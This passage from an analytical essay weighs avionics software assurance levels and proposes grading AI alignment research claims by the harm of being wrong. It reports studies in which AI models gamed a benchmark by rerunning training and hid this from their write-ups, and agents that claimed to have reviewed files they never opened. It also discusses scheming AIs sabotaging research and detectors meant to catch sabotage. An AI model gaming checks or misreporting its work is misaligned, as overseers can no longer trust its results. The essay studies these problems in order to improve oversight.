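| Pascal | 50 | 167 | 50 | 5 |
| Ada | 25 | 50 | 4.8 (generated by a tool) | 2.5 |
| PLM | 20 | Not given | Not given | 2 |
| Lucol | 12.5 | Not given | Not given | 1.3 |
| SPARK | 4 | Not given | Not given | 0.4 |

SPARK is a restricted form of Ada designed for software that must be highly reliable. On these averages, C had between 6 and 42 times as many anomalies per line as SPARK. Language seems to have mattered far more than the choice between Level A and Level B. Some of the gap may come from the teams, though, since a company that chooses SPARK is probably careful in other ways.

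German was arguing against developers who thought that thorough testing made static analysis unnecessary. Level A requires MC/DC and Level B doesn't, so if testing removed these anomalies, Level A code should have had fewer of them. The analysts also found "surprising amounts of dead code" at both levels, which coverage analysis should have exposed. Either some teams did the coverage analysis poorly, or the analysts counted as dead some code that was there deliberately.

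People found more anomalies by reading through the code in walkthroughs than by any other technique, about 60% of the total according to the body of the article. In the conclusion, this becomes up to 60% of the errors present in the code, which is a much stronger claim. The first claim is safer, because nobody knows how many errors remained.

The comparison of levels supports only limited conclusions. German gives no figures for either level, doesn't say how many programs the analysts compared, and doesn't explain what "significant" means. The work is also old. The article is based on a 2001 conference paper by German and Mooney, *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt*, so most of the code probably dates from the 1990s or earlier.

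A bigger problem is that anomaly counts are a poor measure of danger. If the extra work at Level A had removed every safety-related anomaly and nothing else, the total would have fallen by about 1%, and the analysts would still have reported no significant difference. Level A software may also be harder to write, in which case an equal anomaly rate could mean that the extra work helped somewhat.

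We should expect the least difference between Levels A and B, which are only one objective apart in DO-178B. The largest step is from Level D to Level C, and German doesn't compare those levels. The finding is a reason to doubt that MC/DC makes code much cleaner, but it is only weak evidence about whether the system of levels works.

### What it would mean for a standard to work

The NASA researchers who reconstructed the argument inside DO-178C also held a workshop in 2014 on how to find out whether such standards work. Graydon and Holloway explain the title of *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* by saying that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and that it is unplanned if nobody collects the right data.

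The workshop produced four different ideas of what "work" could mean:

- The standard limits how uncertain we are that the software is safe or correct.
- It makes developers less likely to make certain known mistakes, or more likely to catch them.
- It makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out of the industry.
- It gives certifiers the power to insist on a safer design or to block an unsafe one.

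If the standard works by limiting uncertainty, Level A software should have fewer dangerous faults than Level C software, because it goes through more checks. If it works by keeping incompetent companies out, the levels may matter much less, since a good company would write good software at any of them. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared.

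Graydon and Holloway don't accept the good record as proof under any of these definitions. They quote a researcher who claims that standards have "lowered accident rates dramatically" in industries such as aviation. They reply that careful developers might both follow the standard and write safe software without the standard making it safe, and that nobody has measured how closely compliance correlates with safety. This would be hard to measure because the worst failures are so rare, the standards have changed, and some assessors are said to be more lenient than others. A standard that suited older aircraft may also suit newer ones less well, as software becomes more complex and systems more connected.

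The US National Research Council had reached a similar view in its 2007 report, *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* Graydon and Holloway cite its point that definitive evidence is rarely available for any of the techniques that standards require or recommend. They also cite it for several common complaints, including that standards cost too much to follow and focus too much on process and too little on what the software does. The Common Criteria for computer security drew a related criticism, that certification seemed to have little effect on the number of known vulnerabilities in products.

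The security comparison is useful because security flaws are common enough to count, so people can see when a security standard fails. Aviation accidents are so rare that a useless objective could stay in DO-178C for decades without anyone noticing.

### Other explanations for the good record

Rushby thinks the standard probably deserves some of the credit, but lists several other possible causes. A few companies develop most aircraft systems, and most of these companies have long experience and a culture that takes safety seriously. Manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus have worked closely with their suppliers, which helps catch problems between systems. The slow pace of change and the thorough accident investigations mentioned earlier probably help too.

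Redundancy is another explanation, because it can allow an airplane with faulty software to land safely. All three upsets illustrate this. On the 777, the flight computer compared the false readings with those of a backup unit, which softened the first pitch-up. Boeing had kept this protection even though analysis during development suggested it was unnecessary. On the A330, the other two units worked normally throughout. On the A320, the autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds, according to preliminary data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA.

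Level A is especially hard to judge from accident rates. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, so the functions that need Level A software also tend to have the most backup equipment. If these functions seldom cause accidents, that may be due more to the backup equipment than to the 71 objectives for Level A software.

Redundancy can also hide faults until they become dangerous. Johnson and Holloway point out that the 777 flew for four years with a broken accelerometer. The maintenance computer had recorded the failure, but no rule required the airline to replace the unit, and Boeing described that choice as economic. When a second accelerometer failed, the pilots had no checklist for the situation, which the designers had thought impossible.

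Defenders of DO-178C can reasonably answer that these explanations overlap with the effects of the standard itself. Lessons from accident investigations go into new editions, so the standard is one way the industry learns from experience. It may also be partly why experienced companies dominate, because compliance is expensive and difficult for beginners. Rushby adds that standards provide a solid "floor" below which a weaker company would otherwise fall.

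The causes of known failures give the defenders a better argument than the low accident rate does. If DO-178C succeeds in making code meet its requirements, the remaining failures should come mostly from bad requirements, and Rushby finds that they do. However, the 777 is probably an exception, and we would see the same pattern if aviation simply employed very good programmers.

Rushby noticed that, by about 2012, companies were outsourcing much of their software work to suppliers without a tradition of safety culture, and manufacturers were supervising their suppliers less closely. This change could help to distinguish between these explanations. The standard would deserve more of the credit if software from the new suppliers proved as safe as software from the old ones, but if it proved less safe, experience probably mattered more. Experience is not enough by itself, since the suspect A320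 computer came from Thales, a long-established avionics supplier.

### Studies that could compare the levels

Graydon and Holloway describe four strategies for assessing a standard. Each could be applied to the levels, and each has a weakness.

| Strategy | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the overall effect | Compare the dangerous faults found in service under different standards | Accidents are rare, and the groups may differ in other ways |
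| Assess each part | Run experiments on whether MC/DC finds more mistakes | Techniques may work differently in combination |
| Test a necessary condition | Check whether higher levels have fewer dangerous faults | It can reveal a failure but can't prove success |
| Look at past problems | See whether a new objective reduces the problem it was meant to solve | New problems may appear elsewhere |

The third example, which John McDermid proposed at the workshop, is the most direct test of the levels. Researchers would check bug, incident and accident reports to see whether software at higher levels has fewer dangerous faults. If it doesn't, the extra objectives are hard to justify. Fewer faults might not be due to the objectives, though, since companies may put their best engineers on their most critical programs.

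Researchers could deal with that problem by running experiments in which similar teams do the same task at different levels. But a realistic Level A project takes years, and few professional engineers would volunteer for one. Students are easier to recruit, though their results may not apply to experienced teams. Surveys are easier still, but they only show whether engineers believe MC/DC works.

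Reused software might offer a better comparison. When a manufacturer moves a Level C program into an aircraft where it needs Level A, the team has to run the extra checks on the existing code. Every fault they find is one that the Level C process missed. Recording each fault, which activity found it, and whether it was dangerous would give a fairly direct measure of what the higher level adds. Some of the faults might have turned up in any second review, so researchers would also need a few programs that went through a second round of Level C checks as controls.

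Companies would have to share the results, but most are reluctant because the records could help a competitor or a plaintiff. Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted broker that would collect the data, remove the companies' names and pass it to researchers.

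## Could alignment research claims be graded by the harm of being wrong?

There is little evidence that higher assurance levels make aviation software safer, but the principle of requiring more proof where a mistake would do more harm could still apply to alignment claims. These are research conclusions about whether an AI system is aligned or whether a method makes it so. Acting on a false claim might waste a researcher's week or lead a company to release a dangerous system.

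### Handing the research to AI systems

In delegated alignment research, AI systems do most of the work, and people or other AI systems check it. Carlsmith (2025) argues for this approach in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* because working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of work, and there may be little time. If AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI while safety work depends on a small number of slow humans, the safety work will fall behind. Carlsmith also thinks that an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and could help build one.

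The difficulty is knowing whether the research is any good. Carlsmith separates research by how people can judge it:

- In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear measurement improved.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data.
- In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or formal proof, so they mostly have to think about it.

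Alignment research includes a lot of normal science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. It also includes conceptual questions, such as whether a result from today's models will hold for much more capable ones.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the most likely cause of disaster is "slop", meaning AI output that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025) quotes his scenario, in which a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence and gets a plausible but wrong answer. Nobody can test the answer without building a superintelligence, so the company builds one and discovers the error too late. This could happen even if no AI were scheming, meaning deliberately working against its makers.

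A commenter on Demski's post objected that an AI that produces slop should be just as bad at making AI more capable, so it would never help anyone build a superintelligence. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether ideas improve a system in the short run and discard those that fail. Long-run effects are harder to test. An AI could therefore be very useful for building the next system and still give bad advice about whether that system is safe.

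Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give several reasons to expect mistakes made by AIs doing research to be harder to catch than those made by humans. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people don't notice. AIs will also make some mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Many copies of one AI may also make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

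### How good is AI-run research?

Recent tests support part of this worry. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch allowed for slower training and excluded improvements that were out of scope. Fable 5's method didn't help.

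Someone who read only the write-ups would have been badly misled about both results. Each model had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives chance more opportunities to produce a good score, and the transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

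In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a less structured task, answering the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each, and the papers' original authors reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

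The agents proposed sensible hypotheses but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented those weak negative results as findings. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

The sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. But a larger study from Carnegie Mellon University also found serious problems. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), the researchers examined 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114, or 84%. None met all the criteria scientists had set. The study, *Into the Unknown* (2026), warns that a paper can seem sound even if the agent never ran the experiments as described.

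AI systems have also done useful alignment research. Anthropic studied whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. For deception, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. The method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit of the model's behaviour over long conversations.

These results fit Carlsmith's categories fairly well. Anthropic's agents had a measurement to improve, while those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. But Epoch's task had a clear measurement too, and the models gamed it. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better research but may also make mistakes that take longer to find, so readers still need a way to decide how thoroughly to check a claim.

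### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose someone must decide whether to act on a claim that is true with probability p. Compared with not acting, they gain B if the claim is true and lose L if it is false. On average, acting gains

p × B − (1 − p) × L.

This is positive only when

p > L ÷ (L + B).

If the loss is nine times the gain (L = 9B), the claim must be more than 90% likely to be true to justify acting on it. If the loss is 999 times the gain, it must be more than 99.9% likely.

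The rule also permits acting on weak evidence. If being wrong would do only a ninth as much harm as being right would do good, a claim needs only a 10% chance of being true to be worth acting on. A researcher can therefore reasonably spend an afternoon on an unlikely but promising idea, while a company that required 99.9% confidence first would explore almost no new ideas.

Both L and B depend on the alternative to acting. If delay is dangerous, acting on a true claim gains more, so the threshold falls. A company can also reduce L by making a small release that it can stop quickly instead of a full one. If this cut L from 999B to 99B without changing B, the threshold would fall from 99.9% to 99%. B would usually shrink too, since fewer people would benefit, so the company would have to recalculate both.

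### Whether scientists should make this judgement

Philosophers of science have argued about this for decades. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

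Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. He also argued that the harm of being wrong about a hypothesis has no single value, because the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, each with different consequences.

On this view, an alignment researcher would report that a method is 94% likely to work, without having to consider the stakes. A company could then rely on the method where it requires a 90% chance of success, but not where it requires 99.9%.

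Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 94% is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 94%, and must decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists make many uncertain choices before they have a probability to report, and those choices affect the probability. In dioxin research, for example, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which tumours were cancerous. Counting the doubtful cases as harmless makes regulators more likely to allow a dangerous chemical, while counting them as cancer makes needless regulation more likely.

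Alignment researchers have to make similar choices. Owen and Bye write that they can't tell how far the models' reruns reflected deliberate cheating, real confusion or incoherent behaviour. A researcher who counts doubtful cases as confusion will report a lower rate of deception than one who counts them as cheating. Someone who reads "2% of answers were deceptive" won't know which way the researcher counted them.

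Douglas is right that researchers can't leave the stakes entirely to other people, but as Jeffrey points out, the same claim can inform multiple decisions. A level should therefore apply to a claim as used in a particular decision. Researchers should also keep a record of their doubtful cases, so that someone can count them differently if the claim later supports a more serious decision.

### What existing schemes grade

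AI companies already use levels to grade models by how dangerous their capabilities are. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels mark the points at which a model's abilities could become dangerous without extra protection, and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels link stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the levels for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. "Not reached" is also a research claim that could be wrong, but readers can't tell from the label how strong the evidence for it is.

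A safety case, an assurance case that a system is safe, has no built-in grade. Bowkis and colleagues worry about how people will combine the evidence in such arguments. Ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming could all be wrong if they rely on the same theory of how models behave, even though together they would look very convincing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading AI companies. The levels grade how confident an auditor can be in an audit's conclusions.

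| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly from the outside, and some private documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth, internal records and staff | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
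| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data, and any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything, including tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend at least Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

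Their reasoning is close to Rudner's. Lower levels may be appropriate where an audit error would do less harm, and higher levels where people are more worried about the risk or the company has strong reasons to cut corners. However, they apply this to audits of companies, and one audit may depend on hundreds of separate research findings.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) applies ideas taken directly from DO-178C to the documents that govern AI systems, such as the standing instructions a developer gives a model, rather than to research claims. Zietsman wants each document to list the evidence for its claims and the changes that would make it out of date. Medicine's GRADE system is closer to grading research, since it rates the certainty of a body of evidence from high to very low, but it doesn't set a minimum rating for each decision according to the harm of being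 wrong.

### An illustration with four levels

The following hypothetical scheme combines the threshold formula with DO-178C's practice of starting from the consequences of failure. Level 4 is the strictest, and the ratios of loss to gain are assumptions.

| Level | Decision that depends on the claim | Assumed loss if false | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to keep exploring an idea | L = B | Above 50% |
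| 2 | Whether other projects should build on a result | L = 4B | Above 80% |
| 3 | Whether to use a method as one safeguard among several | L = 9B | Above 90% |
| 4 | Whether to deploy a system that could cause a catastrophe | L = 999B | Above 99.9% |

A pilot study might find that a new training method reduced deceptive answers in a small model from 12% to 7%. If that result is wrong, the company wastes a few weeks of follow-up work, so the claim belongs at Level 1.

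Another claim is that a detector that reads a model's internal activity catches 95% of the model's attempts to sabotage code. The company also has people review important changes and limits what the model can access, so this claim belongs at Level 3.

The last claim is that a new model has no hidden goals that would make it dangerous to deploy. The company will release the model if the claim holds up and withhold it otherwise. A mistake could be catastrophic, so the claim belongs at Level 4.

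| | Pilot result (Level 1) | Detector (Level 3) | Deployment finding (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | The same AI repeats the experiment with new random starting points and reports every run | A separate team repeats it with its own code and new data | At least three teams test the claim with different methods |
| Independent checking | None required, but the AI keeps complete records | Someone outside the original team checks the data, scoring software and analysis | An outside organisation checks the raw records and the argument that combines the findings |
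| Counterexample search | The AI examines a sample of the cases where the method failed | A team tries to build models that sabotage code without setting off the detector | One team hides goals in test models to see whether the methods find them; another looks for dangerous behaviour in the new model |

A Level 2 claim would need less checking than the detector. For example, if a group wanted other projects to use its new test for deception, someone else might rerun the code and check a sample of the scores by hand.

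A search for counterexamples differs from replication because its aim is to prove the claim false. A second team could repeat the detector experiment perfectly and still learn nothing about kinds of sabotage that neither team had considered.

#### How many replications are enough?

The number of replications at each level comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a replication succeeds 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Each success then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

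0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16.

| Successful replications | Odds, starting from 1 to 1 | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 2 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 4,096 to 1 | 99.98% |

One success is enough to pass the 90% threshold at Level 3, while Level 4 requires three. If only one in ten such claims is true to begin with, one success raises the probability to just 64%, and even Level 3 requires a second. Given how many defects the Carnegie Mellon researchers found, a company might be wise to assume a low starting probability for AI-generated claims.

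The calculation assumes that the replications don't share a mistake. Suppose there is a 2% chance that they do, for instance because every team uses the same faulty scoring software, and that the mistake would make all three succeed even if the claim is false. Three successes then bring the probability to only about 96%, well below 99.9%. The teams at Level 4 therefore need different methods and software, and someone has to check specifically for anything they still share.

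Faulty scoring software is a realistic example. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined a public ranking in which a general-purpose AI agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on some airline customer service tasks. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the scoring, so the software scored only about half of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures. Scoring the missing half by the benchmark's own rules closed the gap. Liu used only published records and didn't rerun any agents, so this sort of check can take fairly few resources if researchers keep and share their data.

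#### Who counts as independent?

An AI could do much of the checking, but a fresh copy of the AI that did the research would be a poor choice for Levels 3 and 4 because it would probably have the same blind spots. A different company's model would be better, though in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs from different AI systems often failed on the same inputs.

AI checkers may also skip some work. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as those that opened every file. A log of the files an agent opened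 would reveal the ones it skipped, so anyone using an AI checker should compare its report with the log.

The requirements are stricter still if the AI might be scheming. Carlsmith notes that a scheming AI might sabotage its research or hold back its best work, so people need evaluation methods that work even if the AI is trying to defeat them. For the deployment finding, the outside organisation should consider both whether the AI made an honest mistake and whether it could have faked the records.

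#### When the level changes

The detector is at Level 3 only because the company has other safeguards. As with a fuel controller and its monitor, the lower level depends on those safeguards being independent. Suppose the human reviewers miss 10% of sabotage attempts. If the detector misses 5%, as its developers claim, and the two fail independently, then 0.5% of attempts get past both. If the claim is false and the detector misses half, ten times as many get through, or 5%, but the reviewers still catch most of what the detector misses. But if the reviewers look only at changes the detector has flagged, they can't catch anything it misses. The detector is then effectively the only safeguard against sabotage, and the claim may need Level 4.

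A claim may also need a higher level when someone uses it for a new purpose. If the company later cites the pilot result as a reason to deploy a model, the result needs Level 4 checks, even if many people have already cited it. Similarly, Level C software needs to meet Level A requirements if it is reused in an aircraft where Level A applies.

A detector that works on one model may also fail on its successor, even if nobody has changed the detector. Zietsman points to aviation's rules for tools, which require an applicant who uses a qualified tool in a new environment to show that the environment is equivalent to the original one. A similar rule for alignment claims would require the detector's developers to show that their evidence applies to the new model, or to repeat the tests.

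### What the checking would cost

Suppose a company has 100 claims, with 70 at Level 1, 20 at Level 2, 8 at Level 3 and 2 at Level 4. Nobody has measured how much more a research claim would cost at each level, so the table uses the steepest avionics estimates, from Rockwell Collins's figures for lines of code per day, and the shallowest, from Hilderman. The table rounds Hilderman's small difference between Levels B and A to zero. Costs are given as multiples of the cost of one Level 1 claim.

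| Level | Claims | Steep: cost per claim | Steep: total | Shallow: cost per claim | Shallow: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 1 | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.6 | 32 | 1.35 | 27 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.2 | 25.6 | 1.485 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.9 | 11.8 | 1.485 | 3 |
| **All claims, graded** | 100 | | **139.4** | | **111.9** |
| **All claims at Level 4** | 100 | 5.9 | **590** | 1.485 | **148.5** |

Grading takes 24% as much work as checking every claim at Level 4 under the steep estimates, and 75% as much under the shallow ones. If a Level 1 claim takes two days of work, grading saves about 900 days in the steep case but only about 73 in the shallow one. In the shallow case, a company might reasonably check everything at Level 4 to avoid arguments about which level each claim deserves.

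The cost of grading also depends on how the claims are split between levels. If 10 claims were at Level 4, 20 at Level 3, 30 at Level 2 and 40 at Level 1, grading would cost 36% as much as holding all 100 to Level 4 in the steep case and 84% as much in the shallow one.

The steep estimates are probably more accurate for delegated research. The avionics figures include the cost of writing the software, which a company pays at any level. Suppose producing a claim takes one day, and checking it takes one day at Level 1 and ten at Level 4. The total is 2 days at Level 1 and 11 at Level 4, a ratio of 5.5. If an AI reduces the work of producing the claim to the equivalent of a tenth of a day but people still do the checking, the totals become 1.1 and 10.1 days, and the ratio rises to about 9.

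The audit estimates rise about as steeply. If "several million dollars" means three or four million, a year at the highest audit levels costs roughly seven to nine times as much as a typical Level 1 audit. Careful checking of AI research can also take a long time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and Narayanan's (2026) summary of their own study, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs for two papers. Reliable AI checkers would save time and money, especially at the higher levels, where there is more to check.

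Doing the minimum for every claim would cost 100. Grading would cost 39% more with the steep estimates and 12% more with the shallow ones. Even with the steep estimates, the two Level 4 claims account for only about 8% of the graded total, so a company would save little by skimping on them.

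## Where would grading research claims by stakes fail?

Grading saves effort only if most claims stay at the lower levels, but the stakes of a research claim change as people use it for new decisions. When researchers run an experiment, nobody knows which decisions will rely on it two years later.

### When a minor result supports a major decision

A safety team can class the failures of an aircraft function before anyone writes code, because the team knows what the function is for. A research result has no fixed use, so its stakes are harder to grade in advance. One possible solution is to give each claim the level of the highest-stakes argument that relies on it, and to check the claim again whenever it is used in a higher-stakes argument. Software that serves several aircraft functions gets its level in much the same way.

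Suppose the detector from the earlier illustration began with a small experiment and ended up in a deployment decision:

1. **Signal:** in small models, a certain pattern of internal activity appears when the model works against its instructions.
2. **Detector:** a detector built on that pattern catches 95% of attempts to sabotage code.
3. **Deployment:** the detector found nothing in a new model, so the model has no hidden goals that would make it dangerous to release.

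The table uses the steep cost estimates, in multiples of one Level 1 claim.

| Claim | Level when made | Cost | Level after inheritance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Detector | 3 | 3.2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Deployment | 4 | 5.9 | 4 | 5.9 |
| **Total** | | **10.1** | | **17.7** |

Inheritance raises the cost of this chain by 75%, or by 12% with the shallow estimates. Leaving it out would be worse. If each claim only just met its own threshold, and the argument needs all three, the chance that it holds is

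0.5 × 0.9 × 0.999 ≈ 45%.

Even with all three claims at Level 4, the chance that all are true is 0.999³, or about 99.7%, which falls short of 99.9%. To reach 99.9%, each claim would have to be about 99.97% likely to be true. Long chains therefore need either fewer links or stricter checks than Level 4.

The highest level spreads further when each argument relies on more claims. Suppose the company with 100 claims has two at Level 4, each of which relies on two others, which each rely on two more, with no overlaps and the most serious claims used first. Fourteen claims then need Level 4, and grading takes 30% as much work as checking everything at that level, up from 24%. If each claim relies on five others instead of two, 62 claims need Level 4 and the share of work rises to 68%.

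A company can limit the spread by separating what an argument relies on from what only suggested it. If the team tests the detector directly on many models with planted goals, its success rate on those models no longer depends on the claim about the signal. But the deployment decision concerns goals that nobody planted. The main reason to expect the detector to find those is that the signal means what the first experiment suggested, so that small experiment still needs Level 4 checks.

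METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, tried something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. METR (2025) asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected to be "load-bearing" for the argument. Such a list is much shorter than a list of everything the argument cites.

Someone also has to notice when a claim is being used in a new way. That burden should fall on whoever relies on the claim, as it does when a qualified tool is used in a new environment. As Zietsman describes the rules for tools, the test is whether a change affects what the output is evidence for, however small the change looks. The same test works for research only if the original team kept its data, which is a good reason to require complete records even at Level 1.

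### When nobody can list the failures

Inheritance assumes that someone can say how serious the final decision is. According to *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a project on designing software for certification, the requirements process for safety-critical software starts with a list of hazards and an argument that the list is exhaustive. An airplane has a limited set of functions, so engineers can go through them one at a time. A general-purpose AI system has no such set, so nobody can argue convincingly that a list of the ways it might do harm is complete.

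A company can still put an upper limit on the severity without the list, by looking at what the model can access. A model that runs for a week on an isolated machine can do less harm than one that can edit the company's training code, regardless of how well either is aligned. The company also makes only a few kinds of serious decision, such as releasing a model or dropping a human review, and it knows when it is making one. But the limit depends on the isolation holding, so the claim that the model can't get out also needs an assurance level.

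When a claim's severity remains unclear, the cautious default is the highest level, but this is practical only if such cases are rare. Moving 10 of the company's 70 Level 1 claims to Level 4 would add 49 to a total of 139.4, an increase of 35%. The default should probably be temporary, so that someone has a reason to find out what the claim affects.

Having a list doesn't guarantee the right answer either, as Boeing's rating of MCAS showed.

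### Checking against a specification that doesn't exist

Under DO-178C, verifiers check software against its requirements, and the case for safety depends on those requirements being right. Researchers have no agreed specification of an aligned AI system. A verifier can check whether code starts a pump at 2,000 kilograms, but has no such requirement to compare a model with when the claim is that "the model has good goals".

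Most research claims are narrower than that, and each can have its own specification. The detector's developers can state which kinds of sabotage they tested and on which models, what counted as a catch, and what result would have refuted the claim. Another team can check all of this without first defining alignment.

The hard step is then going from the narrow claims to the decision. A 95% catch rate on known kinds of sabotage doesn't establish that a model is safe to release, and no document defines what would. The reply is therefore convincing at Levels 1 to 3 but weak at Level 4, where a mistake would do the most harm.

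Shankar and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They call an assurance case "efficient" if a sceptical reviewer can easily find its flaws by examining individual steps, without testing the whole system. A company could refuse to accept a Level 4 argument until outsiders agreed that its steps were clear enough to challenge. This would show where the argument depends on the missing specification, though it wouldn't supply one.

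### No flights to learn from

The aviation industry can use service records to correct its guidance, and Rushby's statistical account of certification depends on such records. Alignment claims have little comparable evidence. Companies replace models quickly, so experience with one soon applies to a system that few people use. A false claim about hidden goals might also cause no visible failure until a catastrophic one.

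A company could build a substitute by planting errors. It would put false claims through the checks, along with real ones, and count how many got through. Suppose half of all claims are true, true claims always pass, and a check misses a fraction m of the false ones. The chance that a claim is false even though it passed is then

m ÷ (1 + m).

For each threshold, the next table gives the highest miss rate that meets it and the number of planted errors a check must catch in a row to give 95% confidence that its miss rate is no higher.

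| Level | Probability needed | Highest miss rate | Planted errors caught without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 25% | 11 |
| 3 | 90% | 11% | 26 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

A company could run enough planted false claims to test the checks for Levels 2 and 3 within a year or so. No company will run 3,000 of them through three research teams and an outside organisation, so confidence in Level 4 checks would have to come from other evidence. People can also plant only the errors they think of, and AI systems may make others.

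Reviews provide a second source of corrections. METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then an updated version with an appendix on the differences. It expected Anthropic to revise its public report accordingly. A collection of such revisions would show which kinds of claim tend to need correcting, but not which errors every reviewer had missed.

### AI reviewers that share mistakes

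In delegated research, many of the reviewers will be language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers in two public collections of benchmark results, covering 349 and 71 models, and found that models often chose the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models, for example, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

Choosing a reviewer from another company has limited benefit. Other things being equal, models from the same company agreed only 6.6 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the larger collection, and 2.2 points more often in the smaller one. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so although they make fewer errors, a second opinion may catch a smaller share of them.

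*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasters have errors of similar size and an average correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones.

| Forecasters | Correlation | Three are worth | A hundred are worth |
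|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| People | 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Language models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

On these figures, a hundred AI reviewers would be barely better than three. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Reviewers looking for a bug don't share that source of error. The models are also old by now. Still, the results agree with those from the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment that used AI programmers.

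The practical response is to rely less on how many models agree and more on checks that don't depend on a model's opinion, such as rerunning the code, comparing a report with the logs and testing on new data. A blind spot that the models share then does less damage. At the higher levels, people outside the company should also look at the evidence, and two AI companies began to arrange this in late 2026.

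### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

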